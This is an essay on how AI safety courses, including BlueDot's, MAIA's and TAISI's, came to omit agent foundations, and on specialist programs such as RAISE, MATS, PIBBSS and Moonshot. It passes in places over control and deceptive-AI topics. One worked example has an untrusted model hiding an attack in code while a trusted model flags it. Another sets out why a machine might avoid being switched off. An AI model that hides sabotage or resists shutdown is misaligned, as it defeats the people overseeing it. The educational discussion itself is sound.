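The simplest reason these courses leave out agent foundations is lack of time. According to AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*, which describes BlueDot's October 2024 round, participants needed about five hours a week for reading, exercises and a live discussion, for eight weeks, before starting a project. A week on agent foundations would take an eighth of that time from subjects that more participants would use.

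If five of every 100 participants went on to use the theory, a five-hour week on it would take 500 hours of participants' time, or 100 hours for each of those five. A separate 20-hour course for the five would take only 100 hours in total and give each of them four times as much teaching. But this works only if somebody can tell who the five are, and people who have never come across the five-and-ten problem may not know that they would enjoy working on it.

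Experiments on existing models also suit a short course because beginners can see the results themselves. Simon Mylius, who took BlueDot's March 2024 course, recalled activities in which groups tried to get language models to behave in particular ways. A group can tell within minutes whether its attempt worked, but a beginner with a new idea about logical uncertainty may need an expert to find any mistakes.

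In Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), the teacher of another course makes measurement and scale its two main themes. The teacher argues that AI researchers have repeatedly improved whatever they could measure, but concedes that safety is often harder to measure because it can depend on a system's worst behaviour or on interactions among many people and machines. A theory would be most useful in those cases, but none exists.

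Organisers must also consider where their students will work. BlueDot Impact's current course, *Technical AI Safety*, is free, takes 30 hours and is for people who want to enter the field. BlueDot directs them towards fellowships, technical policy jobs and the safety teams at AI companies, which it says work on interpretability, evaluations and alignment. A week on evaluations prepares students for most of these jobs better than a week on Löb's theorem does.

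The case for leaving out agent foundations is weaker if a first course is supposed to show people the whole field, because they can't compare research directions they have never heard of. Richard Ngo designed the original survey so that newcomers could compare directions before choosing one, and in 2024 BlueDot still promised participants "a rich conceptual map of the field". The decision therefore depends partly on whether the course is meant to help people choose a direction or to prepare them for the most common jobs.

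### What BlueDot taught in March 2024

BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) has an icebreaker, seven taught sessions and four sessions on projects. In the first taught session, "AI and the Years Ahead", participants imagine that a secretive company will release a powerful AI system in 24 hours and that only they know about it. Once they have a plan, the facilitator announces that North Korea has stolen the system and is using it to make threats.

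In the second session, "What is AI safety?", participants voted by instinct on common claims, then worked in pairs to find out which beliefs explained their different votes. One claim was that transformative AI (AI that changes society on a vast scale) will be similar to existing technology such as language models. Another was that people must "solve" moral philosophy to align AI with human values.

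The vote on existing technology matters for agent foundations because anyone who expects a new kind of AI has a reason to study agents without assuming how they work. Participants could discuss the possibility of a new kind of AI for half an hour, but the next three sessions were about methods for current systems.

Later in the second session, participants taught each other case studies of misalignment. They had to say what each system was supposed to do, what it did, and whether the misalignment was outer, meaning the designers specified the wrong goal, or inner, meaning they specified the right goal but the system learned a different one.

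The third session covered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training language models on people's judgments. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices. In the usual version, the predicted probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores predict an even split, while a one-point lead for A predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer it. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The scores only approximate what people want, so a model can learn to write answers that sound right but are wrong. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss in "Embedded Agency", but students in these courses learned about the problem through a method that companies use.

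The fourth session was on scalable oversight, or how people can supervise systems that are better than they are at a task. For the later 2024 course, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* lists an hour and 40 minutes of core reading on this, exactly as much as the optional agent foundations unit had in 2023. It includes three proposals:

- Amplification: a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gets help from copies of an AI system, and combines the answers. The system then trains on the combined answers.
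- Debate: two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges, in the hope that a judge can recognise a flaw that they would not have found alone.
- Weak-to-strong generalization: researchers train a strong model on the imperfect answers of a weaker one, which stands in for a human supervisor, and see whether the strong model does better than its teacher.

The success of the last proposal is easy to measure. Suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the strong model would get 90 per cent right if trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75 per cent right after training on the weak model's answers, it has recovered half of the difference.

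Scalable oversight deals with much the same problem as robust delegation in "Embedded Agency", where an agent must trust a successor smarter than itself. An oversight experiment gives students a number to improve, which the theory of robust delegation does not. But researchers can calculate that number only because they already know the correct answers, and the concern is about questions whose answers nobody knows.

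The remaining sessions covered interpretability, technical approaches to governance, and ways to contribute to the field.

BlueDot Impact's course cut time from other subjects as well as agent foundations. In 2023, it had two units on scalable oversight, with 195 minutes of core reading between them. It also had one unit on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal from the right reward, and another on reward misspecification and instrumental convergence, the tendency of different goals to lead to similar behaviour. In 2024, the oversight units became one, and the subjects of the other two no longer had units of their own. This suggests that BlueDot was condensing the whole course, though it kept a session on oversight and none on agent foundations.

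### The extra session in June

Three months later, BlueDot had a session to fill. The course had seven taught sessions, and adding one would bring it in line with most of BlueDot's other courses, which had eight (BlueDot Impact, 2024). BlueDot also dropped the separate introductory week on machine learning, which had confused participants because it had no discussion, and moved the essential parts into the first week.

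BlueDot used the extra session for robustness, unlearning and control. Robustness here means a model keeps behaving well when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training. Control means designing safeguards that should work even if a model is trying to get around them.

For example, suppose an untrusted model writes 1,000 pieces of code, one of which contains a deliberate attack, and people have time to check 20. If they choose at random, they have a 2 per cent chance of finding the attack. A weaker model that they trust could first rank the code by how suspicious it looks. If it puts the attack among the top 20 in 70 per cent of cases, checking those 20 raises the chance to 70 per cent. They don't need a theory of the untrusted model's goals to do this, but they do need to know how well the weaker model recognises attacks.

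BlueDot explained its choice by saying that control had been part of the governance session, where it seemed out of place and took time from other material. It also said that robustness and unlearning were active research areas missing from the course, that participants had expressed interest in them, and that they were important for preventing catastrophic misuse and loss of control. BlueDot did not mention agent foundations in this explanation, although it was also missing from the course.

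BlueDot planned no other drastic changes because the March participants liked the course so much. Their approval shows that a first course can succeed without agent foundations, but not whether they would have valued the theory, which the course didn't offer.

### The page of topics not covered

In June 2024, BlueDot Impact published a page for participants that briefly described topics the course had left out, with two paragraphs on agent foundations. The October version kept those paragraphs and also directed readers to the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and a 2023 review article for other research directions.

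BlueDot described most of the course as "fairly empirical" and aimed at neural networks like today's. It said this might not be enough, because developers may build future systems with different technology and because the field has not agreed on what alignment is or what properties an aligned system should have. BlueDot said agent foundations researchers try to provide the building blocks for solving such problems, and that their work is "in some ways" the basic science of alignment.

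This high praise is compatible with BlueDot having just left agent foundations out. Medical schools can train good doctors without teaching quantum chemistry, even though chemistry depends on it. The comparison is imperfect in one respect, because chemists have a working theory that doctors can safely take for granted, while the basic definitions in alignment are still unsettled by BlueDot's own account.

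The only reason BlueDot gave on either page for leaving topics out was that an eight-week, part-time course can't cover everything. This applies to every omitted topic, so it doesn't explain why BlueDot dropped agent foundations in particular. The other omitted topics suggest that BlueDot was not excluding only theory. They include developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's structure changes during training, and research in which people deliberately build deceptive models to study them, both of which involve experiments on neural networks.

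Cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems interact, has a separate entry on the page. In 2023, BlueDot included a text on cooperation and conflict in the agent foundations unit. It also listed "technical moral philosophy", the search for good goals to give advanced AI, and noted that this often overlaps with agent foundations. Parts of the old unit therefore appear under at least three headings on the page, but readers have to work out the connections themselves.

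### The exchange on the EA Forum

The removal came up in an online discussion about teaching. On 25 March 2024, Jamie B, who had helped to found BlueDot, published *How Educational Courses Help Build Fields* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism. The post drew lessons from AI Safety Fundamentals for people who wanted to design courses in other young fields (Jamie B, 2024).

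One commenter was tempted to create a course on conceptual alignment, meaning work on the field's basic ideas, especially since BlueDot had dropped agent foundations. But in a footnote they called the removal "quite a reasonable decision". They thought agent foundations was less urgent if advanced AI was likely to arrive soon, and that most participants would gain little from a week on it so early in their studies. They also worried that the week would go badly because many in each group would wonder why they were being taught it.

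The last two reasons are about when to teach the theory and don't bear on whether it is true or useful. They would still apply if advanced AI were decades away. They are also guesses about participants, and at least one group in 2023 chose agent foundations over the default unit on governance.

The commenter's proposed course was for a narrower audience of people who had spent years around the AI safety community, or a couple of months reading seriously, and who already knew why others worried about advanced AI. The commenter thought progress on conceptual alignment depended less on the number of people working on it, so it made sense to teach a few who were further along.

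Each week would cover one question in two sessions, the first on the readings and the second for participants to try out their own ideas on each other. The commenter also suggested debating open disputes, such as whether training on human feedback already solves outer alignment.

Jamie B, a commenter, liked the idea of two sessions but had found open discussion sometimes less valuable than working towards an answer to a specific question. Jamie B suggested that participants could choose those questions at the end of the first session, to give them time to read and think.

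Jamie B also advised interviewing three to five experts before writing a curriculum, and asking them what story they would tell about agent foundations and which readings they would recommend. The commenter agreed to ask for the experts' views before showing them a draft, so that the draft would not influence their answers. The draft could borrow from the old agent foundations week, Alignment 201, MIRI's research guide and a training program by John Wentworth.

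Another participant in the discussion recommended starting even a theory course with the basics of machine learning and reinforcement learning. They also wanted a document that explained each assumed term and linked to one useful post about it, because some people understand an idea without knowing its name.

Jamie B's post argues that without a course, even determined people might miss the most important ideas and would waste time putting the readings in order. Jamie B was responding to some critics who had said that AI safety needed no course because serious people could find the source material themselves. Jamie B did not apply the argument to agent foundations, but it counts against removing the subject, because both problems are worse in a field where the material is scattered and authors define an agent in different ways. The argument supports having a course on agent foundations somewhere,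 but not necessarily as the first one people take.

A harsher critic on LessWrong thought BlueDot had designed its course to send people into empirical work at AI companies, and complained that newcomers had no well-known alternative. The critic also objected to BlueDot's shorter "fast-track" course, in which three of the five items in the section on why aligning AI is difficult were about training on human or AI feedback. That course, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, had its final round in February 2025, but the criticism applies to any course that explains the difficulty of alignment mainly through current training methods. Such a course will have prepared people for the wrong problem if future systems fail for other reasons.

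### BlueDot's current course

"Technical AI Safety" has six units, none of them on agent foundations, and participants can finish the course in six days or six weeks. The units cover, in order, the technical challenge, training safer models, detecting danger, understanding AI, minimising harm and starting to contribute.

In 2022, Ngo's students chose one of three theoretical results to read about. According to BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, students now spend an hour on how a company of their choice (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta) tests its models for safety, and two hours on interpretability in practice.

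BlueDot Impact's opening unit, *Unit 1*, retains some of the old concerns. It lists one reading on specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal goal without doing what its designers wanted, and another on recent models that exploit flaws in their rewards. It also lists Ajeya Cotra's "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning", which imagines an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates sincerely want to help, some only want to please the child, and some have plans of their own, but all of them can behave well in an interview.

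The child has the problem that Demski and Garrabrant call robust delegation, which readers can understand without Löb's theorem. The story doesn't explain why an agent might struggle to justify trusting even its own future self, and explaining that requires the logic.

### Student courses in Toronto and at MIT

Other organisers have followed BlueDot. AI Safety Fundamentals invited workplace groups and student societies to reuse the 2024 curriculum and session plans, and a Toronto group did. TAISI describes its *Alignment Fellowship F25* (2025) as almost a copy of BlueDot's alignment curriculum. The eight-week course begins with an introduction to large language models and ends with ways to contribute, and no week is on agent foundations. When BlueDot removes a subject, groups that copy its course can lose that subject without deciding to drop it.

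The MIT group MAIA has its own syllabus, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), with eight weeks of material plus a self-paced introduction to machine learning. Participants do all the required work in the weekly meetings. The weeks cover trends and timelines, outer alignment, inner alignment, threat models, control and oversight, interpretability and evaluations, governance, and careers.

MAIA updates the experimental material quickly. In the spring 2026 version of its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the week on interpretability included alignment auditing, in which investigators look for hidden flaws in a model. By summer, the description of that week mentioned evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Organisers of an empirical course have to keep making such changes, whereas "Embedded Agents" could stay on a reading list for years. That helps teachers, but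 it also suggests that the questions it raises remain open.

MAIA's course at MIT has no week devoted to agent foundations, but *Week 4* covers two related ideas, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, under threat models. Participants learn to explain both, with a core reading on the orthogonality thesis and a Robert Miles video on instrumental convergence. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very capable machine would not automatically want what people want.

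Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will often pursue the same means. Suppose a machine can bring about any of three outcomes while it is running, and the fourth is that someone switches it off. If each of the four is equally likely to be its favourite, the machine has a reason to avoid being switched off in three cases out of four, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. With 99 outcomes available while it is running, that rises to 99 cases out of 100.

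The calculation assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be the favourite. Developers don't choose goals at random, and they could try to train a machine that accepts being switched off. MIRI's 2014 agenda includes the question of how to design such an agent so that it also has no incentive to manipulate the people who can switch it off. The MIT syllabus covers why shutdown could be a problem, but has no week on the theory of how to solve it.

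### Which ideas survive

MAIA's headings cover about half the topics in Demski and Garrabrant's "Embedded Agency". MAIA's week on outer alignment covers the gap between what designers intend and the goal they write down, which the paper treats as part of robust delegation. The week on inner alignment covers deception, reward tampering and systems that learn the wrong goal. The paper discusses most of these dangers under robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

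The other two parts, decision theory and embedded world-models, have no corresponding week, and neither do logical uncertainty and self-trust. These subjects make up agent foundations in its narrow sense.

One explanation is that researchers can now demonstrate, in trained models, some of the problems these courses still cover. A teacher can show students a system that exploits its reward, but has no comparable example of a deployed model failing because it could not reason about its own source code. Demski and Garrabrant's worry that developers will rely on the wrong basic concepts is much harder to demonstrate in a classroom.

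Shorter and more academic courses follow a similar pattern. Google DeepMind's *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team*, which has 75 minutes of talks and exercises, includes arguments for instrumental subgoals (the shared means in instrumental convergence). A Stanford course concentrates on interpretability, robustness and evaluations. A textbook course on AI safety, ethics and society has a chapter on single agents, but divides it into monitoring, robustness, alignment, systemic safety and the relation between safety and general capabilities.

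Lens Academy's introductory course uses one main book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, its founder says in the discussion of *Reflections on Lens Academy*. The founder considers the book imperfect but fairly compelling on the risk of AI takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote some of the older texts on agent foundations, so newcomers can now learn MIRI's conclusions about danger without first studying its research problems.

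### Agent foundations by year

The table covers the later editions of AGI Safety Fundamentals and courses that groups were running in 2025 and 2026. It counts only units or parts of units explicitly about agent foundations. A reading on instrumental convergence listed under threat models doesn't count, and neither would a single theoretical text in a unit on something else. The minutes are the organisers' estimates for core reading on agent foundations.

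| Year | Course | Unit | Core minutes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | AGI Safety Fundamentals | Week 6, shared with interpretability | 55 | Core |
| 2022 | AGI Safety Fundamentals | Week 7, shared with governance and careers | 25 to 30 | Core |
| 2023 | BlueDot Impact, alignment course | Unit 8 | 100 | Alternative to governance |
| March 2024 | BlueDot Impact, alignment course | None | 0 | Absent |
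| June and October 2024 | BlueDot Impact, alignment course | None | 0 | Absent, with a short description on a separate page |
| Autumn 2025 | TAISI, alignment fellowship | None | 0 | Absent |
| Spring and summer 2026 | MAIA, AI Safety Fundamentals | None | 0 | Absent |
| 2026 | BlueDot Impact, Technical AI Safety | None | 0 | Absent |

The number of minutes was highest in the last year before the subject disappeared, but it had already stopped being compulsory.

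This is a small sample of introductory courses and can't show how common agent foundations is across the whole field. It leaves out follow-up courses such as Alignment 201, and university courses on decision theory or logic that cover some of the same material under other names. Three of the rows also largely reflect a single decision, because BlueDot designed the 2024 courses and TAISI copied one of them.

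## Specialist programs for people who already know the basics

Smaller programs have taught agent foundations, or the preparation for it, to people who already know why others worry about advanced AI. The argument for teaching it separately is that the theory takes too long for a survey course and only a few people need it. The EA Forum commenter who proposed a course on conceptual alignment made a similar argument.

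In *Superintelligence risk education that scales*, Lens Academy's organisers complain that most introductions to AI safety touch on many topics, and that people often finish them unable to explain why alignment is hard. But they also think far too few people understand the subject deeply, and they want to teach more people. Shallow introductions therefore don't justify a small program without a further reason, such as a shortage of teachers or the difficulty of the mathematics.

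Organisers also disagree about how to use the extra time. Some have taught mathematics, some have trained research skills, and others have sent teams straight to open problems.

### RAISE and the mathematics

RAISE, whose founder later regretted writing original lessons, began by teaching mathematics. It took over a course that Erik Istre and Trent Fowler had built and abandoned in 2015, and published the first module on LessWrong in May 2018. The team announced in *Soon* (2018) that it had already written at least 20 weeks of material and would release a module every Friday, but it soon slowed to one every two weeks. Each module assigned selected parts of textbooks on subjects such as logic, set theory, probability and computability. The team hoped that a fifth of the material in a bachelor's degree would teach 80 per cent of the relevant concepts.

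*Fundamentals of Formalisation level 1* covers basic logic. Before moving on, students had to be able to translate an everyday argument into symbols, judge whether it was valid, and explain how to prove each basic kind of statement. For example, someone might argue that rain makes the grass wet, the grass is wet, and so it rained. A truth table lists every combination of true and false. In the row where it didn't rain but the grass is wet, both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid. The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem also depends on the truth-table rule for "if" statements.

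Students who thought they knew a subject could skip to the final problems to check their knowledge. The RAISE team reported in *AI Safety Prerequisites Course* that level 1 had 45 pages of reading and could take ten hours for someone new to logic. The team split the level into smaller parts, put problems with solutions into the lessons, and added levels on proof by induction and on a simple model of a computer called an abacus machine.

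The team promised that anyone who finished the track would be ready to understand most work in AI safety. When a reader asked whether it was specific to MIRI, one of its makers replied that their background was purely in the foundations of mathematics, so MIRI's approach had been the natural place to start. A commenter on *Soon* said that students could already find plenty of material on logic and computability, the textbook subjects RAISE was teaching, but little on how to combine them into agent foundations and nothing good on how to work out what question to ask.

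RAISE stopped operating in June 2019. Its founder writes in *RAISE post-mortem* that more than 80 people signed up as volunteers but most did not turn up consistently, and that for much of its life the project never had more than two months' money in hand. One large research organisation then ended its experimental funding, and the Long-Term Future Fund turned down a grant request. An insider told the founder that AI safety already had a lot of low-quality research and needed to grow in quality more than in quantity. That view counts against any program that makes the field easier to enter, although a course in proof may also help people find errors in their own work.

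Others doubted that mathematics was what newcomers lacked. In *Why were people skeptical about RAISE*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one respondent said that mathematical thinking, such as being able to prove Pythagoras's theorem from first principles, is extremely useful, but that mathematical knowledge, such as knowing the theorem, mostly isn't. The respondent guessed that this was true even of MIRI-style work. Another respondent expected the most valuable contributions to come from people who ask questions nobody has thought of, which is hard to teach.

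Mathematical knowledge matters more to someone who has already chosen a research program. A later online course taught the learning theory behind Vanessa Kosoy's work to people who knew as much mathematics as a university math major, with or without the degree. According to *Announcement*, a mathematician who had worked with Kosoy for two years would teach it, with an hour of lecture, an hour of discussion and about two hours of problems each week.

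One of its topics was PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the study of how many examples a learner needs. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 possible rules is correct, and a learner picks any rule that fits 100 random examples. A rule that is wrong more than a tenth of the time has a chance of less than 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of fitting them all. There are fewer than 1,000 such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is below 3 per cent. The learner can therefore be 97 per cent sure that the rule it picked is right at least nine times in ten. This guarantee assumes that the correct rule is among the 1,000, an assumption that infra-Bayesianism is meant to work without.

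### Wentworth's training at MATS

John Wentworth's study guide had told people which subjects to learn. As a mentor in summer 2022 at MATS (then known as SERI MATS), a research program for new alignment researchers, he tried to teach the thinking directly. The cohort had 31 fellows and seven mentors, and spent five weeks online and eight in Berkeley (MATS, *Summer 2022*). Wentworth (2022) explains in *MATS Models* that he used his work with participants to test his best guesses about how to produce strong researchers.

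He put them in teams of three: a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who helps the others explain their ideas and writes up the results. He thinks that at most three people can actively work on one thing together, and that one person rarely has even two of these skills. Members were responsible for making sure their own part got done, but he encouraged them to do each other's work as well.

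Wentworth wanted an experimentalist on a team working on theory because almost all possible theories are false, and experiments provide a lot of information for ruling them out. Researchers also need theory to choose which experiments to run, because there are too many to run them all. If ten yes-or-no features of a system might matter, there are 1,024 combinations to test, and with thirty features there are more than a billion.

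Most of the training consisted of workshops. Participants began by writing down everything they could think of about the systems that natural selection and gradient descent (the usual method of training neural networks) tend to produce, for use in later exercises. In another workshop, they read the abstract of a paper from an unfamiliar field and invented a concrete example after every sentence, while a partner complained that the examples were too vague. Wentworth found that almost everyone was too polite in the partner's role.

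They also looked for three examples of a familiar concept, such as a stable equilibrium, that were unlike any they had thought of before. He told them to use experiments to look for a useful way of viewing a system instead of testing a single hypothesis, since a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information. Near the end, they played out a "game tree" of alignment, listing strategies, how each would fail, how to patch it and how the patch would fail, until they could see which problems recurred.

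In one exercise, participants read through a program and estimated how long each part would take to run, assuming a billion steps a second. For example, multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, so a good estimate is about one second. Participants could check their estimates within minutes by running the program.

### Turning a party into a conjecture

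The conjecture workshop was closer to agent foundations research, and participants had no known answer to check their work against. They worked in pairs. One tried to turn their own intuitive argument into a mathematical claim. The other, the facilitator, asked questions but did not suggest ideas or dispute the argument, because a vague idea is easily lost when someone else replaces it with a clearer one.

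Wentworth illustrates the steps with a host who wants ten people in one room on a particular night. If each guest could spend the evening in 20 ways, there are 20¹⁰ (about ten trillion) possible evenings, and the host wants one of them. Whenever the host says something abstract, the facilitator asks what it corresponds to physically.

The host first claims that all ten invitations must give the same time and place, because sending different details to half the guests would ruin the party. The host then generalizes this to say that a system that steers part of the world into a small set of states must take actions that "point in the same direction". The facilitator has the host repeat the general claim slowly, name each thing in it, and say what kind of mathematical object each one is.

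In Wentworth's formal version, P′ is a probability distribution over evenings on which the party succeeds. Wentworth claims that many of the host's actions must rank near the top of the available ones when scored by E[log P′(*X*)], where *X* is the resulting evening. An action scores well if it makes a typical successful party likely.

The last step is to "wiggle" the example, changing whatever can change in the story and seeing whether the mathematics allows the same changes. Suppose the host would be equally happy with seven or eight o'clock, and could put up with one absence. One suitable P′ is:

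| Evening | P′ | log₂ P′ |
|---|---|---|
| All ten guests come at seven | 0.40 | −1.3 |
| All ten guests come at eight | 0.40 | −1.3 |
| One particular guest stays at home and the other nine come at the same time | 0.01 | −6.6 |
| Five guests come at seven and five at eight | 0 | −∞ |

Any of the ten guests could be missing at either time, so the third row stands for 20 evenings and the probabilities add up to 1. The host can move the party by an hour without changing the score, as long as every invitation moves too. If the host had put all the probability on seven o'clock, the formula would have ruled out a good party at eight. The facilitator would have asked what was free to vary in the story and let the host notice the mismatch.

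Changing the story further can show that the claim itself needs work. If the host sends a single group message, ten people still end up in one room, but only one action was necessary, so there were no other actions for it to be consistent with. The claim seems to need another condition, perhaps that each action affects only a small part of the world. The pair would then return to the story and try again. Even if they succeed, they finish with a conjecture that still needs a proof.

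Wentworth did not know how often people should repeat the workshops or whether the skills would last. Participants told him that doing each workshop once was very valuable, but their reports do not show whether they became better researchers.

### "Key Phenomena in AI Risk"

PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers from other disciplines into alignment, ran a course that discussed the dangers of AI before the mathematics. It lasted seven weeks in summer 2023. For the second round, from November 2023 to January 2024, the organisers added a week for reflection, made the readings more focused and promised more technical optional texts, according to PIBBSS's *Announcing new round of Key Phenomena in AI Risk reading* (2023). The course was free, and participants read for at least two hours before each 90-minute online discussion.

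The curriculum is about "consequentialist cognition", which means choosing actions by predicting their consequences. In the first round, participants began with why a machine might be able to think this way and why people might struggle to direct it. They then studied instrumental convergence, systems that try to predict everything, and the possibility that close monitoring favours deceptive systems. The last topic was how a collection of optimising systems could push the world in a harmful direction without a shared plan, as when several companies each pollute a river a little.

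PIBBSS chose these topics to stay largely neutral about solutions. A biologist or philosopher can follow them without knowing Löb's theorem, and may know more than the facilitator about how cells or institutions pursue goals. But the participants mainly held discussions, so they got less practice turning ideas into mathematics than Wentworth's participants did.

The organisers planned six groups of four to eight people for the second round, or 18 to 42 participants excluding one facilitator per group. In the comments, an organiser from PIBBSS estimated that the course would run about three times a year, but stressed that this was unconfirmed.

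### Five weeks on an open problem

The Moonshot Alignment Program had participants start research almost immediately. AI Plans, a volunteer group, scheduled it for 2 August to 6 September 2025 and asked for at least ten hours a week. In *Directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks*, the organisers invited anyone to apply, with or without research experience. Applicants sent a CV, then answered 15 timed multiple-choice questions, which for agent foundations covered theoretical computer science, probability and decision theory. Those who qualified formed teams, preferably of three to five people, and proposed a research direction. Abram Demski, co-author of "Embedded Agency", was one of the mentors.

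According to the Moonshot Alignment Program's *Agent Foundations Theory research guide*, participants in the theory track would start from idealised agents such as AIXI, find where these break down in realistic conditions, and look for simple mathematical definitions of "wanting", "agency", "learning" and "preference". The definitions also had to be biologically plausible, meaning that a human brain could contain the mechanism they describe. This requirement is hard to meet for older results such as logical induction, whose algorithm is far too slow.

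The Moonshot Alignment Program's *Applied Agent Foundations* describes a separate track in which teams would choose a theory that nobody had implemented and build a working version. The organisers warned that by "agent" they did not mean a language model acting on its own.

The organisers' working notes, *Sponsorships*, contain a plan for the five weeks. Teams would first define an approach and design experiments that could prove it wrong. They would then spend two weeks building and testing at increasing scale, after which they would try to break their own method and document how it failed. In the last week they would write a summary and prepare a poster for an online session where senior researchers would vote on the best work. This schedule suits the applied track better than the theory track, because an unfinished proof can't be tested at increasing scale.

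The notes also list the mathematics behind each research direction. For example, work on tiling agents, which must be able to trust successors that reason as they do, needs logic and provability theory. A team without this background could spend most of its five weeks learning it. The organisers had heard this from researchers they interviewed, and noted a minimum of four months for progress in one direction and a single paper that took a quarter of its author's time for a year.

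The organisers expected written guides to make up for a shortage of mentors. They told potential sponsors that the program was "not mentor limited", although they had told applicants that the number of places was fixed because mentoring was limited. The guides weren't ready in time, so the idea wasn't fairly tested.

The organiser reported in the comments on the program's announcement that the event had drawn 298 signups and included some good talks, but had gone "extremely badly" because of disorganisation. It started two weeks late, largely because the organisers had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants. At ten minutes each, 298 replies would take about 50 hours. For the next event, the organiser planned to prepare for longer and limit feedback to 100 people. RAISE had also relied on volunteers at first, and in both cases the organisers spent much of their time on the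 administration needed for teaching.

### What the programs count as agent foundations

"Agent Foundations for Superintelligence-Robust Alignment" prepares people for MIRI's problems, as RAISE did, though in a different way. *Self-study* lists it as a self-study guide by Alignment Ecosystem Development. The guide introduces a group of thinkers who expect an alignment method to keep working for superintelligence only if it is precisely specified and has strong theory behind it. The title defines the subject by its purpose, so a theory of present-day systems would belong only if it also helped with far more capable ones.

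Kosoy's definition is wider. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she starts from AIXI but argues that every fundamental question about intelligent agency is relevant to alignment. She reasons that if an AI system lacks some aspect of agency that people don't understand, it is probably too weak to protect humanity. If it has that aspect, nobody knows why or how, and it is probably unaligned because alignment is a small target. This argument explains why her students need so much theory, but it doesn't help a teacher decide what to cut, because it makes every basic question about agency relevant.

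*Theory*, part of an online review of alignment research, treats agent foundations more narrowly than MIRI's 2014 agenda did. It lists ten papers under agent foundations and four more under a separate heading for tiling agents, whereas the agenda included the related problem of trust in successors as one of the subject's six topics.

Jesse Hoogland, who directs the research organisation Timaeus, described the 2024 ILIAD conference to Filan, in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, as a meeting on singular learning theory, computational mechanics, agent foundations and other theoretical approaches to AI safety. Singular learning theory explains how neural networks generalise by studying how their errors vary with their internal settings. Computational mechanics studies how little of the past a system must remember to predict the future as well as possible.

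Hoogland's list treats agent foundations as one theory among several, and the newer theories are easier to test. Timaeus trains many small models and measures them. One measure from singular learning theory tends to rise as part of a model memorises more patterns, so a student can test the theory on an existing network.

Wentworth and PIBBSS instead widened the range of agents they studied. Wentworth's participants looked for features shared by evolved organisms and trained networks, and PIBBSS recruited people who study living minds and societies. Participants in both programs, like readers of Wentworth's study guide, might still need to learn more logic before reading MIRI's papers.

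### Who hears about them

Separate programs have limited reach because people must have heard of the field before they can apply, and the entry requirements narrow the audience further.

| Program | Entry requirement | Time | What participants produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE prerequisites | None, but written mainly for science and mathematics students | At least 20 weeks planned | Solutions to problems |
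| MATS, summer 2022 | Selection in several stages | 13 weeks | Mentored research |
| PIBBSS, second round | CV, motivation and previous exposure to AI risk | 8 weeks, at least 3½ hours a week | Discussion |
| Moonshot Alignment Program | Multiple-choice test and team proposal | 5 weeks, at least 10 hours a week | Research poster |
| Learning theory course | Mathematics at the level of a university major | 4 hours a week | Solutions to problems |

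Organisers have tried to reach people beyond their usual applicants. PIBBSS considered how much difference the course would make to each applicant, which favours people who would not have learned the material anyway. The Moonshot organisers drafted letters to university heads and neuroscientists, and paid for a video by a YouTuber with about 28,000 subscribers. In *Sponsorships*, they claimed that around half of their applicants had PhDs, though they were seeking sponsors at the time.

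They still did much of their advertising within the community. PIBBSS announced its course on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and the Moonshot organisers and RAISE both used LessWrong. PIBBSS might want a philosopher of biology who never visits these sites, but that person would need to hear about the course from someone else. Hoogland described a more direct method to Filan. He looks for questions other researchers are working on that singular learning theory might help with, then goes to talk to those researchers.

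Some sceptics of RAISE thought that capable people need no course, as did the critics whom Jamie B answered. One respondent in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE* roughly agreed, and thought MIRI would gain little from people who struggled to become typical researchers there. However, a commenter on *Soon* pointed out that some people who want to work on agent foundations have jobs and are no longer at university, so well-chosen materials could save them time.

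The number of people a program needs to reach depends on how many already work in the field. The Moonshot organisers estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on what they called the hard part of alignment. Two teams from an earlier event they ran had continued working together, and the organisers thought a repeat of that result would add about ten people. The program, which had 298 signups, would then enlarge the field substantially, provided the teams kept working after the poster session.

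## Whether the theory is worth teaching when AI is built by deep learning

Organisers who teach agent foundations and those who leave it out disagree partly about whether the theory applies to the AI systems that companies are building. Those systems are neural networks trained by deep learning, whereas much of the theory is about agents that search for proofs or weigh explicit hypotheses. Ngo told his students only that people disagree a lot about the theory's relevance.

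Doubters often conflate the claim that the theory does not describe trained networks with the claim that it cannot produce anything useful before advanced AI arrives. These claims need different evidence, because a theory could describe networks accurately and still not produce anything useful in time, or it could have little to do with today's networks but have decades to become useful.

### The argument that the theory does not describe networks

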